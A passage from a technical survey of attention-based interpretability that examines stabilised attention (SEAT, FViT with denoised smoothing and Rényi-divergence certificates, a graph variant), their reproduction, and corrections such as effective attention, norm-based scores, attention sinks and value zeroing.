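Hu and colleagues did not run Jain and Wallace's shuffling test on SEAT. If shuffling SEAT's weights makes no difference to the output, SEAT is stable in the way that Jain and Wallace objected to. If large changes to the weights still alter the output while small ones do not, the weights remain relevant to the prediction. Hu and colleagues' comprehensiveness scores do not replace this test, because deleting a word from the text also changes the hidden states, so the prediction can fall even if the attention weights are irrelevant.

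### SEAT++

In *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a second definition, SEAT++, and a method for training a vector to meet it. SEAT++ builds on SEAT and aims to make the interpretation itself more stable under perturbation, which SEAT's stability condition does not cover. They report that SEAT and SEAT++ were both more stable than the baselines, with almost no loss of accuracy, in experiments with the same three types of encoder and six measures of stability, interpretability and accuracy.

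Stabilising the weights directly is a sensible correction, because a person reading a heat map sees the weights, not how robust the model is to noise. But it does not make raw attention a better standard to copy.

The classifiers in these experiments are also small by current standards. The original SEAT experiments covered only binary classification, mostly of texts of about 20 tokens, and left question answering and inference between sentences for future work. A model that generates text has many heads in every layer and no single pooling vector to replace. Applying SEAT to such a model would require choosing which weights to stabilise, and the results for one pooling layer give little indication of how well that would work.

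## Smoothing with noise to guarantee stable explanations

SEAT's definition does not limit how much a change in the input can alter the attention weights. The team that proposed SEAT later took up this problem for image models in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise, and averages the resulting explanations. The added noise lets them prove that a small enough change to the image cannot alter the averaged explanation much. None of the training methods described so far has such a proof.

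A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The standard version cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An explanation is a heat map laid over the image.

### What a Faithful Vision Transformer has to satisfy

Hu and colleagues call a model a Faithful Vision Transformer (FViT) if two conditions hold for every image $x$ and every altered image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of it:

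$$\text{Top-}k\text{ overlap:}\quad V_k\big(w(x'),w(x)\big)\ge\beta$$

$$\text{Prediction:}\quad D\big(y(x'),y(x)\big)\le\gamma$$

Here $w(x)$ is the vector of patch scores, $V_k$ is top-k overlap, $y(x)$ is the predicted distribution over classes and $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. With $k=10$ and $\beta=0.8$, at least eight of the top ten patches must stay the same. The second condition is needed because a ranking does not determine a prediction. In the three-word film review, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rank the words in the same order as 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, but the probability of "positive" is 0.838 with the first set and 0.765 with the second.

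The FViT definition perturbs the image instead of the attention vector, so the change passes through the whole network, and it directly limits how much the heat map can change. Unlike SEAT, it does not require the new scores and predictions to stay close to those of the original model, so a model that gives every image the same heat map and the same prediction is an FViT for any $R$.

Hu and colleagues justify the word "faithful" by dividing faithfulness into completeness (the explanation covers everything relevant to the prediction) and stability. They say attention is already complete and lacks only stability. They do not test this claim, and Pruthi and colleagues' models give reason to doubt it, because those models used words that had almost no attention weight. Stability alone can also be of little use in practice. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation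 methods for image models, attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, was one of the most stable methods on a standard vision transformer, but its heat maps were nearly flat.

### Adding noise and removing it

The method builds on randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Ordinary classifiers cope badly with noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) therefore proposes cleaning each copy first with a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise. Hu and colleagues apply the same procedure to explanations and call it denoised diffusion smoothing (DDS). For each copy of the image, it has four steps:

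1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value.
2. Find the step $t$ at which the diffusion model expects this much noise, and rescale the noisy image to match. The diffusion model works on images multiplied by $\sqrt{c_t}$ with added noise of variance $1-c_t$, where $c_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The right step is therefore the one where $\sigma^2=(1-c_t)/c_t$.
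3. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image.
4. Run the transformer on this estimate and record its prediction and its heat map.

DDS then averages the heat maps and uses the share of copies assigned to each class as that class's probability. The transformer needs no retraining.

The default noise level is 8/255, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues match it to step 45, but the two settings do not seem to agree. With their published noise schedule, the formula gives about step 6, or step 16 if the diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1. The noise at step 45 is 2.5 to 5 times as strong, so it is unclear how much noise the experiments used.

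Hu and colleagues describe DDS as fast because denoising takes 0.32 seconds per copy. The time is nearly the same for step 8 (0.318 seconds) and step 193 (0.333 seconds), which suggests that the diffusion model removes all the noise in one pass. However, Hu and colleagues also suggest repeating the process, for example 100,000 times, which would take about nine hours per explanation at that speed.

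### Why noise gives a guarantee

Suppose two images differ slightly. Adding strong noise to each produces two clouds of noisy images that overlap almost completely, so any computation on a noisy image will give nearly the same spread of results for both. The proof measures the difference between the clouds with Rényi divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For a chosen number $\alpha>1$,

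$$D_\alpha(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb E_{u\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Take a single colour value first. Let $P$ and $Q$ be Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$ and means $r$ and 0. The ratio $P(u)/Q(u)$ is $\exp\big((2ur-r^2)/2\sigma^2\big)$. Raising it to the power $\alpha$ and averaging over $Q$ gives $\exp\big(\alpha(\alpha-1)r^2/2\sigma^2\big)$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\alpha-1$ leaves $\alpha r^2/2\sigma^2$. The noise on each colour value is independent, so the divergences of all the values add up, and $r^2$ becomes the squared Euclidean distance between the images. This is the result that *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) uses to certify predictions:

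$$D_\alpha\big(N(x,\sigma^2I)\,\Vert\,N(x',\sigma^2I)\big)=\frac{\alpha\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\le\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Applying the same computation to both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. Denoising an image, classifying it and computing its heat map are all such computations, so the limit also holds for the predictions.

The same limit applies to the averaged heat map because it is also a probability distribution. If we draw one patch from each noisy copy's map, with a probability equal to the patch's score, the averaged map gives each patch's overall chance of selection. This argument requires every map to have non-negative scores that sum to one, as attention weights do.

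Now let $B$ be the smallest divergence at which a condition could fail. The condition is safe if the divergence stays below $B$, which requires enough noise:

$$\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}<B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sigma^2>\frac{\alpha R^2}{2B}$$

For the definition's prediction condition, $B$ is simply $\gamma$. To guarantee that the most likely class stays the same, $B$ depends on the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two leading classes:

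$$B=-\ln\Big(1-p_1-p_2+2\big(\tfrac12(p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big)$$

With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 and $\alpha=2$, $B$ is 0.588, so $\sigma$ must be more than 1.3 times $R$.

For the heat map, the smallest harmful change makes the scores on either side of the top-k boundary equal. Suppose an image has only four patches, with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the top two must not change. Making the second and third scores equal takes a divergence of only about 0.02 at $\alpha=2$, so $\sigma$ must be more than about 7 times $R$. Since both conditions have to hold, the larger of the two noise levels is required.

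If the second and third patches had equal scores, $B$ would be zero and no amount of noise would give a guarantee. Adding noise can also be counterproductive because it tends to flatten the averaged map and make the predictions less confident, both of which lower $B$.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed the heat map part of this argument for convolutional image classifiers in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*. Before averaging the noisy maps, they replace the scores in each one with fixed values that depend only on rank, so the top pixel always gets the same score and every map has the same total. Hu and colleagues leave this step out. That does no harm for attention weights, but other kinds of heat map would need rescaling.

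### How much the guarantee covers

The certified radius is far smaller than the attacks in the experiments. By default, Hu and colleagues let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255. An image has 150,528 colour values, so the Euclidean length of the change can reach about 12.2. With noise of 8/255 and class probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, the guarantee for the prediction covers changes of length 0.024, about 500 times shorter. Even with noise five times as strong, the covered length would be about 100 times shorter than the attack. The proof therefore does not cover these attacks, and any success against them is an experimental finding.

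The heat maps in the experiments come from Transformer Attribution, which combines attention with gradients and with relevance scores passed back through the layers, so they are not raw attention weights either. The proof could cover such maps after rescaling, since it holds for any computation on the noisy image. But the guarantee applies to the average of the maps, and according to their appendix, Hu and colleagues instead dropped the lowest 10% of pixels from each map and then took the maximum across maps at every pixel. A maximum can depend on one extreme map.

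*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies each pixel of an explanation separately. In its tests on a standard vision transformer, gradient-based maps had low certified robustness at radii of 0.10 to 0.22. RISE, which finds important regions by covering random parts of the image, did much better.

### The original experiments

The main test compares heat maps with outlines that people have drawn around the object in each picture. Pixels with values above the map's mean count as object and the rest as background, and pixel accuracy is the share that match the outline. On attacked ImageNet photographs, Hu and colleagues report a pixel accuracy of 0.65 for raw attention, 0.73 for Transformer Attribution and 0.76 for Transformer Attribution with DDS. The test measures plausibility, so if a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will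 highlight the water and score badly.

The pixel-removal test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It blanks out 10% to 90% of the pixels and measures the area under the model's accuracy curve. As with removing words, a small area is good if the most important pixels are removed first, and a large area is good if the least important are. Under attack, DDS reduced the first area from 38.1 to 15.3 and raised the second from 48.6 to 63.2. Noise without denoising reduced the first area to 21.4, and denoising without added noise reduced it to 18.5.

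Hu and colleagues also checked the certified radius by attacking the smoothed classifier outside it. They changed the prediction in 23% of attempts at 1.5 times the radius and 64% at twice the radius, so the radius is not excessively cautious. They report no equivalent check for the heat maps.

This result is hard to reconcile with the others. If attacks at twice the radius succeed 64% of the time, attacks a hundred times larger should almost always succeed, but another table gives DDS an accuracy of 83% under the default attack. The most likely explanation is that the attacker in the main tests targeted the plain transformer and ignored the denoising, although Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model. Every percentage in that table is also a multiple of 1/47, which suggests that the test used only 47 images.

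*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could matter by testing diffusion denoising on a family of vision transformers. With light denoising (step 10), accuracy was 46.3% under the standard attack and 2.2% under a stronger one, even though neither attack took the denoising into account. The defence was weaker still when the attacker included the denoiser in the calculation. Heavy denoising (step 396) withstood every attack, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 80.6% and made depth estimates up to 57% worse. Step 45 is much closer to the light setting than to the heavy one.

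Hu and colleagues themselves report a smaller drop in accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy was 85.2% without DDS, 84.8% with noise of 5/255 and 79.6% with noise of 10/255. They give no figure for the default of 8/255.

### The reproduction

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the ImageNet experiments using an incomplete and outdated public notebook. The original authors said a newer version of the code existed but did not provide it, and had not answered a second request when the reproduction was published. Kurek and colleagues therefore had to guess some settings. Following the notebook, they used two noisy copies per image in the main tests. They did not attempt the other two datasets, for which they had neither the experiment scripts nor the trained models.

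The table gives pixel accuracy under the default attack. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and DeiT is a similar model trained differently. The methods listed between raw attention and Transformer Attribution are other ways of tracing influence through the layers, and Attribution Rollout is a newer one that Kurek and colleagues added.

| Heat map | ViT, original study | ViT | ViT with DDS | DeiT | DeiT with DDS |
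|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GradCAM | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Attribution Rollout | – | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The main result replicated. Under attack, DDS raised Transformer Attribution's score on ViT from 0.73 to 0.77, a slightly larger gain than in the original study. Transformer Attribution scores 0.80 without an attack, so DDS recovered more than half of the loss caused by the attack. The gain on DeiT was larger. The pixel-removal test on 4,000 images produced the same ranking of methods as the original study, although the strength of the attack made less difference.

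The claim that DDS improves any explanation method was less well supported. On DeiT, raw attention fell from 0.66 to 0.60 on one segmentation measure and also got worse on the other two. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS helps methods that use gradients, but rollout does not use them and still gained 0.04 on ViT. The raw attention scores in the two studies are not quite comparable, because Hu and colleagues took the weights from the first layer and Kurek and colleagues from the last.

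Kurek and colleagues also found a pattern in the original results table that real measurements would hardly ever produce. Each method scores exactly 0.02 more than the one before it (0.01 for classification accuracy), and DDS adds exactly 0.03. DeiT scores exactly 0.01 more than ViT, and a third model exactly 0.02 more. All but two of the table's 144 numbers fit this pattern, across three datasets and several measures.

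The classification accuracies in the table are also odd because they rise from 0.78 to 0.82 across explanation methods, even though all the methods explain the same ViT's predictions and a heat map cannot change a prediction. Elsewhere in the paper, the plain model's accuracy under the same attack is zero. The original table is therefore poor evidence, and the main support for DDS comes from the reproduction.

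DDS also required much more computation. Explaining the 4,276 segmentation images with Transformer Attribution took about 56 minutes without DDS and over ten hours with it. For GradCAM on DeiT, the time rose almost fourteenfold. Estimated carbon emissions rose from 98 to 471 grams for Transformer Attribution on ViT, and from 38 to 617 grams for raw attention. Kurek and colleagues reject the claim that DDS is efficient enough for large-scale use because it adds only a few points of pixel accuracy under attack.

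### Which way the noise inequality goes

Kurek and colleagues could not verify either of the two main theorems as printed. The first states that the predicted class stays the same if $\gamma$ is at most the value of $B$ for the two leading classes. In their counterexample, the divergence exactly equals $B$, so the two classes can tie. Changing "at most" to "less than" fixes this.

The second theorem states how much noise turns a transformer into an FViT. Kurek and colleagues object that its proof uses an undefined term, "utility robustness", and that it involves finding the smallest divergence that *preserves* the top-k overlap instead of the smallest that breaks it. Both objections are correct about the wording, but the mathematics seems sound. The undefined term appears to be another name for the definition's prediction condition. The heat-map formula also nearly agrees with the replacement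 that Kurek and colleagues take from Liu and colleagues. In the four-patch example, the original gives $B=0.0197$ and the replacement gives 0.0202. The values differ because Rényi divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the two formulas put them in opposite orders. The Gaussian limit is the same in both, so either formula works.

The revised theorem contains a worse mistake. It requires $\sigma^2$ to be *at most* the larger of two terms of the form $\alpha R^2/2B$. In the four-patch example, that would allow any noise level up to about 7 times $R$, including zero, which gives no guarantee. The derivation above requires $\sigma^2$ to be *greater* than both terms. Kurek and colleagues' own proof derives this lower bound for each term separately, then reverses the inequality when combining them. They also misquote the original theorem, which states the inequality in the correct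 direction.

Their objection to the definition is more important. They argue that it covers only stability, and would call a model that satisfies it a robust vision transformer, not a faithful one. This seems right, since even a model that always answers "dog" satisfies it.

### A version for graphs

Graph neural networks work on data made of nodes and edges, such as products linked when customers buy them together. In attention-based graph networks, each node updates its vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, and the weights serve as an explanation of which neighbours mattered. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose a substitute for these weights called Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI).

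FGAI has more in common with SEAT than with FViTs. It uses no noise smoothing and offers no certificate, and its definition perturbs the attention vector, not the graph. The reasons given are the same as for SEAT, plus the cost of training against changes to the input. The definition keeps SEAT's three conditions and adds a fourth, under which the leading neighbours must stay the same when a small perturbation $\rho$ changes the substitute $\tilde w$:

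$$V_k(\tilde w,\tilde w+\rho)\ge\beta\quad\text{for all }\lVert\rho\rVert\le R$$

This condition amounts to a clear gap in weight between the last neighbour in the top $k$ and the first one outside it. For example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top two stay the same as long as the absolute changes add up to less than 0.2. As with SEAT, though, nothing limits how much a change in the graph can alter the weights.

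The loss term for the fourth condition also seems to have no effect. It reuses SEAT's surrogate loss, which adds up the differences between two vectors over their leading entries. Here the two vectors are $\tilde w$ and $\tilde w+\rho$, so the differences are the entries of $\rho$. The worst case is $R/k$ whatever the weights are, so training cannot reduce it. In an ablation on the standard graph attention network, removing this term only lowered F1 under attack from 0.864 to 0.859. In a graph transformer, F1 fell from 0.832 to 0.760, which the formula does not explain.

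In their experiments, Hu, Huang and colleagues perturbed the graph by adding 20 new nodes and 20 random edges, then chose the new nodes' features to do as much damage as possible. On a graph of photographic products, this cut the standard network's F1 from 0.821 to 0.236. With FGAI, F1 barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.864. The attention weights also moved about a fifth as much as in the standard network, as measured by JSD.

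Ordinary adversarial training achieves much of this improvement. On the same graph, it kept F1 at 0.823 after the attack and made the weights almost as stable as FGAI did. FGAI's advantage was larger on a graph of physics researchers (0.949 against 0.789), but with a newer attention network, adversarial training did better on the product graph (0.875 against 0.825).

To test whether the weights still explained the predictions, Hu and colleagues removed edges in order of weight and counted how many nodes the model still classified correctly. On unperturbed graphs, FGAI behaved much like the original attention. On some attacked graphs, the original networks became more accurate as their lowest-weighted edges were removed, which the researchers take as a complete loss of interpretability. With FGAI, removing the lowest-weighted edges reduced accuracy only a little, while removing the highest-weighted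 ones reduced it a lot, as should happen if the weights explain the predictions. However, the original networks may have improved simply because the injected edges were among those with the lowest weights, so that removing them partly undid the attack.

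## Correcting attention for the content it carries

How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the value vector that the weight multiplies. A heat map of raw weights leaves out the value vector, but several substitutes take it into account. They work on a trained model, one layer at a time, without retraining or added noise, so the model's predictions stay the same. Tests need to show whether the new scores are more faithful than raw weights and whether they are more stable.

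### When different weights give the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights that leave a prediction unchanged. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that alternative weights exist for any attention head when the text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. They describe the head's weights in this case as not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them uniquely.

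The three-word film review shows why. Its words have one-dimensional values of 2, 1.8 and −1, and the raw weights give an output of 1.64. So do all weights of the form

$$(0.6+2.8s,\quad 0.3-3s,\quad 0.1+0.2s)$$

These weights sum to one for any $s$, and none is negative as long as $s$ is between −0.214 and 0.1. "Gripping" has zero weight at one end of that range, and "funny" has zero weight at the other.

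A head's output for one token has $d_v$ numbers, where $d_v$ is the length of the value vectors, but a text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. At least $n-d_v-1$ independent changes to the weights therefore leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so a 128-token text allows at least 63 such changes for every token in every head. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax makes them all positive, so this limits only the size of the changes, which may have to be tiny if one token has nearly all the weight.

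### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that makes no difference. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after multiplication by $W_O$, so that a row of weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. The vectors $z$ for which $zT=0$ form the null space of $T$, and adding any of them to $a$ leaves the output unchanged. Effective attention is $a$ minus its projection onto the null space, which is the closest vector to $a$ that has no effect:

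$$a^{\perp}=a-\text{Proj}_{\text{null}(T)}(a),\qquad a^{\perp}T=aT$$

In the film review, effective attention is about 0.40, 0.36 and −0.20. The output is still 1.64, but the scores no longer sum to 1, and one is negative. Brunner and colleagues accept this because the sign may be informative, and "slow" does lower the logit here.

A more serious problem is that every set of weights in the family above has the same effective attention, including the set that gives "gripping" no weight. If a head produced that set, blanking the value vector of "gripping" would change nothing, yet effective attention would still rank "gripping" first. This is because the formula depends on the raw weights only through the output. It finds the smallest scores that could have produced that output from these value vectors, which may not be the weights the head used.

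To see how much the correction matters in practice, Brunner and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective and raw attention were identical, as the theory predicts. The correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked sharply on the separator token, which marks the end of each passage, but effective attention did not.

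Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared raw and effective attention on five language tasks, using an image classifier to sort BERT's attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes appear when many tokens attend to the same one, and are mostly due to separator tokens. The share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 27.9% with raw attention to 11.5% with effective attention on one set of sentence pairs, and from 31.8% to 13.0% on pairs of possible paraphrases. The separator also no longer dominated in the last layer on all but one of the tasks where it had before, while the weight on the classification token, which starts every text, hardly changed.

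The paraphrase result is hard to explain because Brunner and colleagues give an average length of 58 tokens for the development set of the same dataset, and raw and effective attention should be identical at that length. Sun and Marasović may have padded every text to 128 positions and counted the padding as tokens. Their raw-attention figures for two of the five tasks also match in four of the five pattern categories, which suggests a copying error. Neither study removed words to test whether effective attention identifies the ones that matter to the prediction.

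### Which alternatives a head could produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a real model might be unable to compute an experimenter's alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise a similar objection to Brunner and colleagues' proof. If a head's keys have $d_k$ numbers each, its table of query-key scores for a text has a rank of at most $d_k$, so at most $d_k$ of its rows are independent and the rest are combinations of them. The head can produce alternative weights only if they come from a score table within this limit.

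This limit comes from the size of the keys. Brunner and colleagues' proof already includes the requirement that weights be non-negative and sum to one, so that requirement does not restore identifiability.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the objection on IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions, then took logarithms to recover the scores that softmax would need as input. Every alternative required a score table of full rank, but the head's keys limited the rank to 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

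Random alternatives are a weak test, though, because a random table nearly always has full rank. Counting variables suggests that other alternatives exist within the rank limit. In a 128-token text with keys and values of size 64, the weights have about 12,200 independent variables under that limit, and reproducing the head's output imposes 8,192 conditions. That leaves about 4,000 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, roughly half as many as without the rank limit. With keys of size 32, there are more conditions than variables, so the weights would usually be unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues also conclude that smaller keys make attention more identifiable and that ordinary heads can still have alternatives.

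Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore suggest building models with smaller keys, or with value vectors that have as many dimensions as the longest text has tokens. Neither change seemed to harm accuracy in small one-layer classifiers. On IMDb, accuracy was 80.3% with keys of size 64, 88.8% with keys of size 8, and 87.7% with the longer value vectors and keys of size 64. These are new models, so they do not help to explain an existing one. Bhardwaj and colleagues also did not test whether the more identifiable weights were better explanations.

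Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, changed the projection instead. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the result always sums to one. For the film review it gives 0.47, 0.44 and 0.09. Its entries can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove otherwise. With values of 0, 1 and 10 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is about 0.55, 0.49 and −0.04.

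Efficient attention was also tested on Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, with the expectation that it would match between the original model and the adversary. The distance between the two was between 0.15 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. The theory does not really predict a match, because it assumes that both models have the same hidden states, and the adversary is trained separately and has its own.

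### Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose a simpler correction. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token, so they score each token by the length of the vector it adds:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\lVert a_{ij}\,v_jW_O\rVert=a_{ij}\,\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$$

To score a whole layer, they add a token's vectors from all the heads and take the length of the sum, so contributions that cancel between heads do not count.

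In the film review, the scores are 1.20, 0.54 and 0.10, the absolute values of weight times contribution. A token with a large weight still scores low if its value vector is very short. For example, a separator with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 scores 0.09, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 4 scores 0.4.

This score would also reveal that Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model relied on the pronouns, which had tiny attention weights but very long vectors. But it would miss this reliance in their BiLSTM, which moved the information to neighbouring words, because the score assigns each contribution to the position that attention took it from.

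Length also ignores direction. Two tokens that add long vectors in opposite directions both score highly, even though they cancel out in the output.

In BERT, the correction makes a large difference for some tokens. On 992 Wikipedia passages, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators, so the more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones but received nearly the same attention weights.

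Kobayashi and colleagues compared the norm-based scores with raw weights by testing how well each matched words with their translations. They trained German-to-English transformers from five random seeds, took the German word with the highest score for each English word, and counted disagreements with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for raw weights and 25.0% for the norm-based scores, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an established alignment program. In a version of the model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the error rate was 38.7% for raw weights and 26.3% for the norm-based scores. Agreement with human alignments measures plausibility, so this is only indirect evidence that the norm-based scores are more faithful.

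### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but has little to do with the meaning of the text. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in BERT, large language models, and models that process images. It attributes them to softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still place its attention somewhere.

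Recent studies explain much of how this happens. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, and in Llama-2-7B the first token's hidden state grows much larger in norm at the layer where the sink appears. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the next step, starting from a few numbers in the sink token's hidden state that become very large. When the model rescales this hidden state before attention, the other numbers shrink to almost nothing, leaving nearly the same vector whatever the token was. In heads that have a sink, the key computed from this vector lies close to the queries of other tokens, so the sink token gets high attention scores.

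A long hidden state may not in itself cause a token to become a sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a token in the middle of a text became a sink when researchers prevented it from attending to earlier tokens, but not when they only made its hidden state longer. It also finds that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even without the special token that normally begins the text.

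A sink is harmless if its value vector is short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the argument as an inequality:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Big\rVert\le\sum_j a_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Suppose a sink has 95% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, and no other value vector is longer than 2. The length of the head's output is then at most 0.095 + 0.1 = 0.195. By attending to the sink, the head leaves the token's hidden state almost unchanged, but a heat map of raw weights would show the sink as by far the most important token.

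Simply deleting sinks from the heat map would sometimes be wrong. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that sinks often have short value vectors, but that those with long ones can dominate the output at many positions. Norm-based scores can distinguish the two kinds of sink.

Even a sink with a short vector may do something useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports evidence from models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing the largest component of the sinks' keys moved attention elsewhere and made two such models worse on two benchmarks. The harm could have come from forcing heads to attend to irrelevant tokens rather than from losing information the sinks carried. But turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector improved performance,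 so that vector's direction seems to matter. If the sink's vector is nearly the same in every text, it may act as a fixed adjustment, which would do little to explain why the model reached one prediction rather than another.

### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

Norm-based scores still leave out the residual connection, which adds the previous hidden state to the attention output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to include both exactly.

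Normalisation looks like an obstacle because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum, which depends on every token. But once the model has processed the text, that standard deviation is a known number. If $y=\sum_j y_j$ is the sum before normalisation, each part can be rescaled separately:

$$\text{LN}(y)=\sum_j g(y_j)+\beta,\qquad g(y_j)=\frac{y_j-\text{mean}(y_j)}{\text{sd}(y)}\odot\gamma$$

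Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. A token's score is the length of its rescaled part. The score of the token that the layer is updating also accounts for that token's previous hidden state.

Kobayashi and colleagues used these scores to measure how much of a token's new hidden state comes from other tokens. The table gives this share, averaged across all layers, for BERT and RoBERTa.

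| Included in the calculation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Also layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Raw weights make a token appear to draw almost entirely on its context, but in the full calculation it appears mostly to keep the information it already had. This helps explain why researchers could replace the learned weights in many heads with uniform ones and lose little accuracy.

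The residual connection changes the balance between a token and its context, but before normalisation it does not change the ranking of the other tokens. The correction for value vectors is therefore more important to someone who wants to know which context words mattered most. In later layers, the hidden state that the residual connection carries forward already contains context from earlier layers, so the low percentages do not mean that context matters little to the final prediction.

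### Value zeroing

The rest of the layer is a feed-forward network, which contains most of the layer's parameters. Its output cannot be split exactly into one part per token, because it is not linear. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) gets round this with an experiment on the layer, called value zeroing. To find out how much token $i$ depends on token $j$, the researchers set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, rerun the layer, and compare the new hidden state $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ with the original:

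$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\big)$$

The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same. Deleting the word would change them, so the result would reflect both the loss of the word's content and a shift of attention to other words.

The measure is based on an angle, so a contribution counts only if it changes the direction of the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state of (3, 0) receives (0, 1.2) from "gripping" and (0.5, 0) from "funny", ignoring the feed-forward network. The result is (3.5, 1.2). Zeroing "gripping" gives a score of 0.054, while zeroing "funny" gives 0.001, because "funny" mostly makes the vector longer. With norm-based scores, "funny" would get about 40% as much credit as "gripping". The angle is a reasonable choice for BERT, since layer normalisation removes most differences in length.

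The tests used sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In one, "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the researchers masked "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" determines the answer, and BERT was right 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after. A good score should therefore be high for "pictures" in the row for the masked word. In every layer, value zeroing gave such words more credit than the other layer-based scores did. Raw attention gave them less than random scores would.

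Two further tests used rank correlations. The first compared the credit given to the deciding word in each layer with how easily a separate classifier could tell, from the masked word's hidden state in that layer, whether the word was singular or plural. The second, which is closer to a test of faithfulness, multiplied the scores across layers to trace them back to the input words. It then blanked out each input word in turn and compared the word's score with the fall in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the correlations before and after fine-tuning.

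| Score | Reading number, before | Reading number, after | Blanking words, before | Blanking words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
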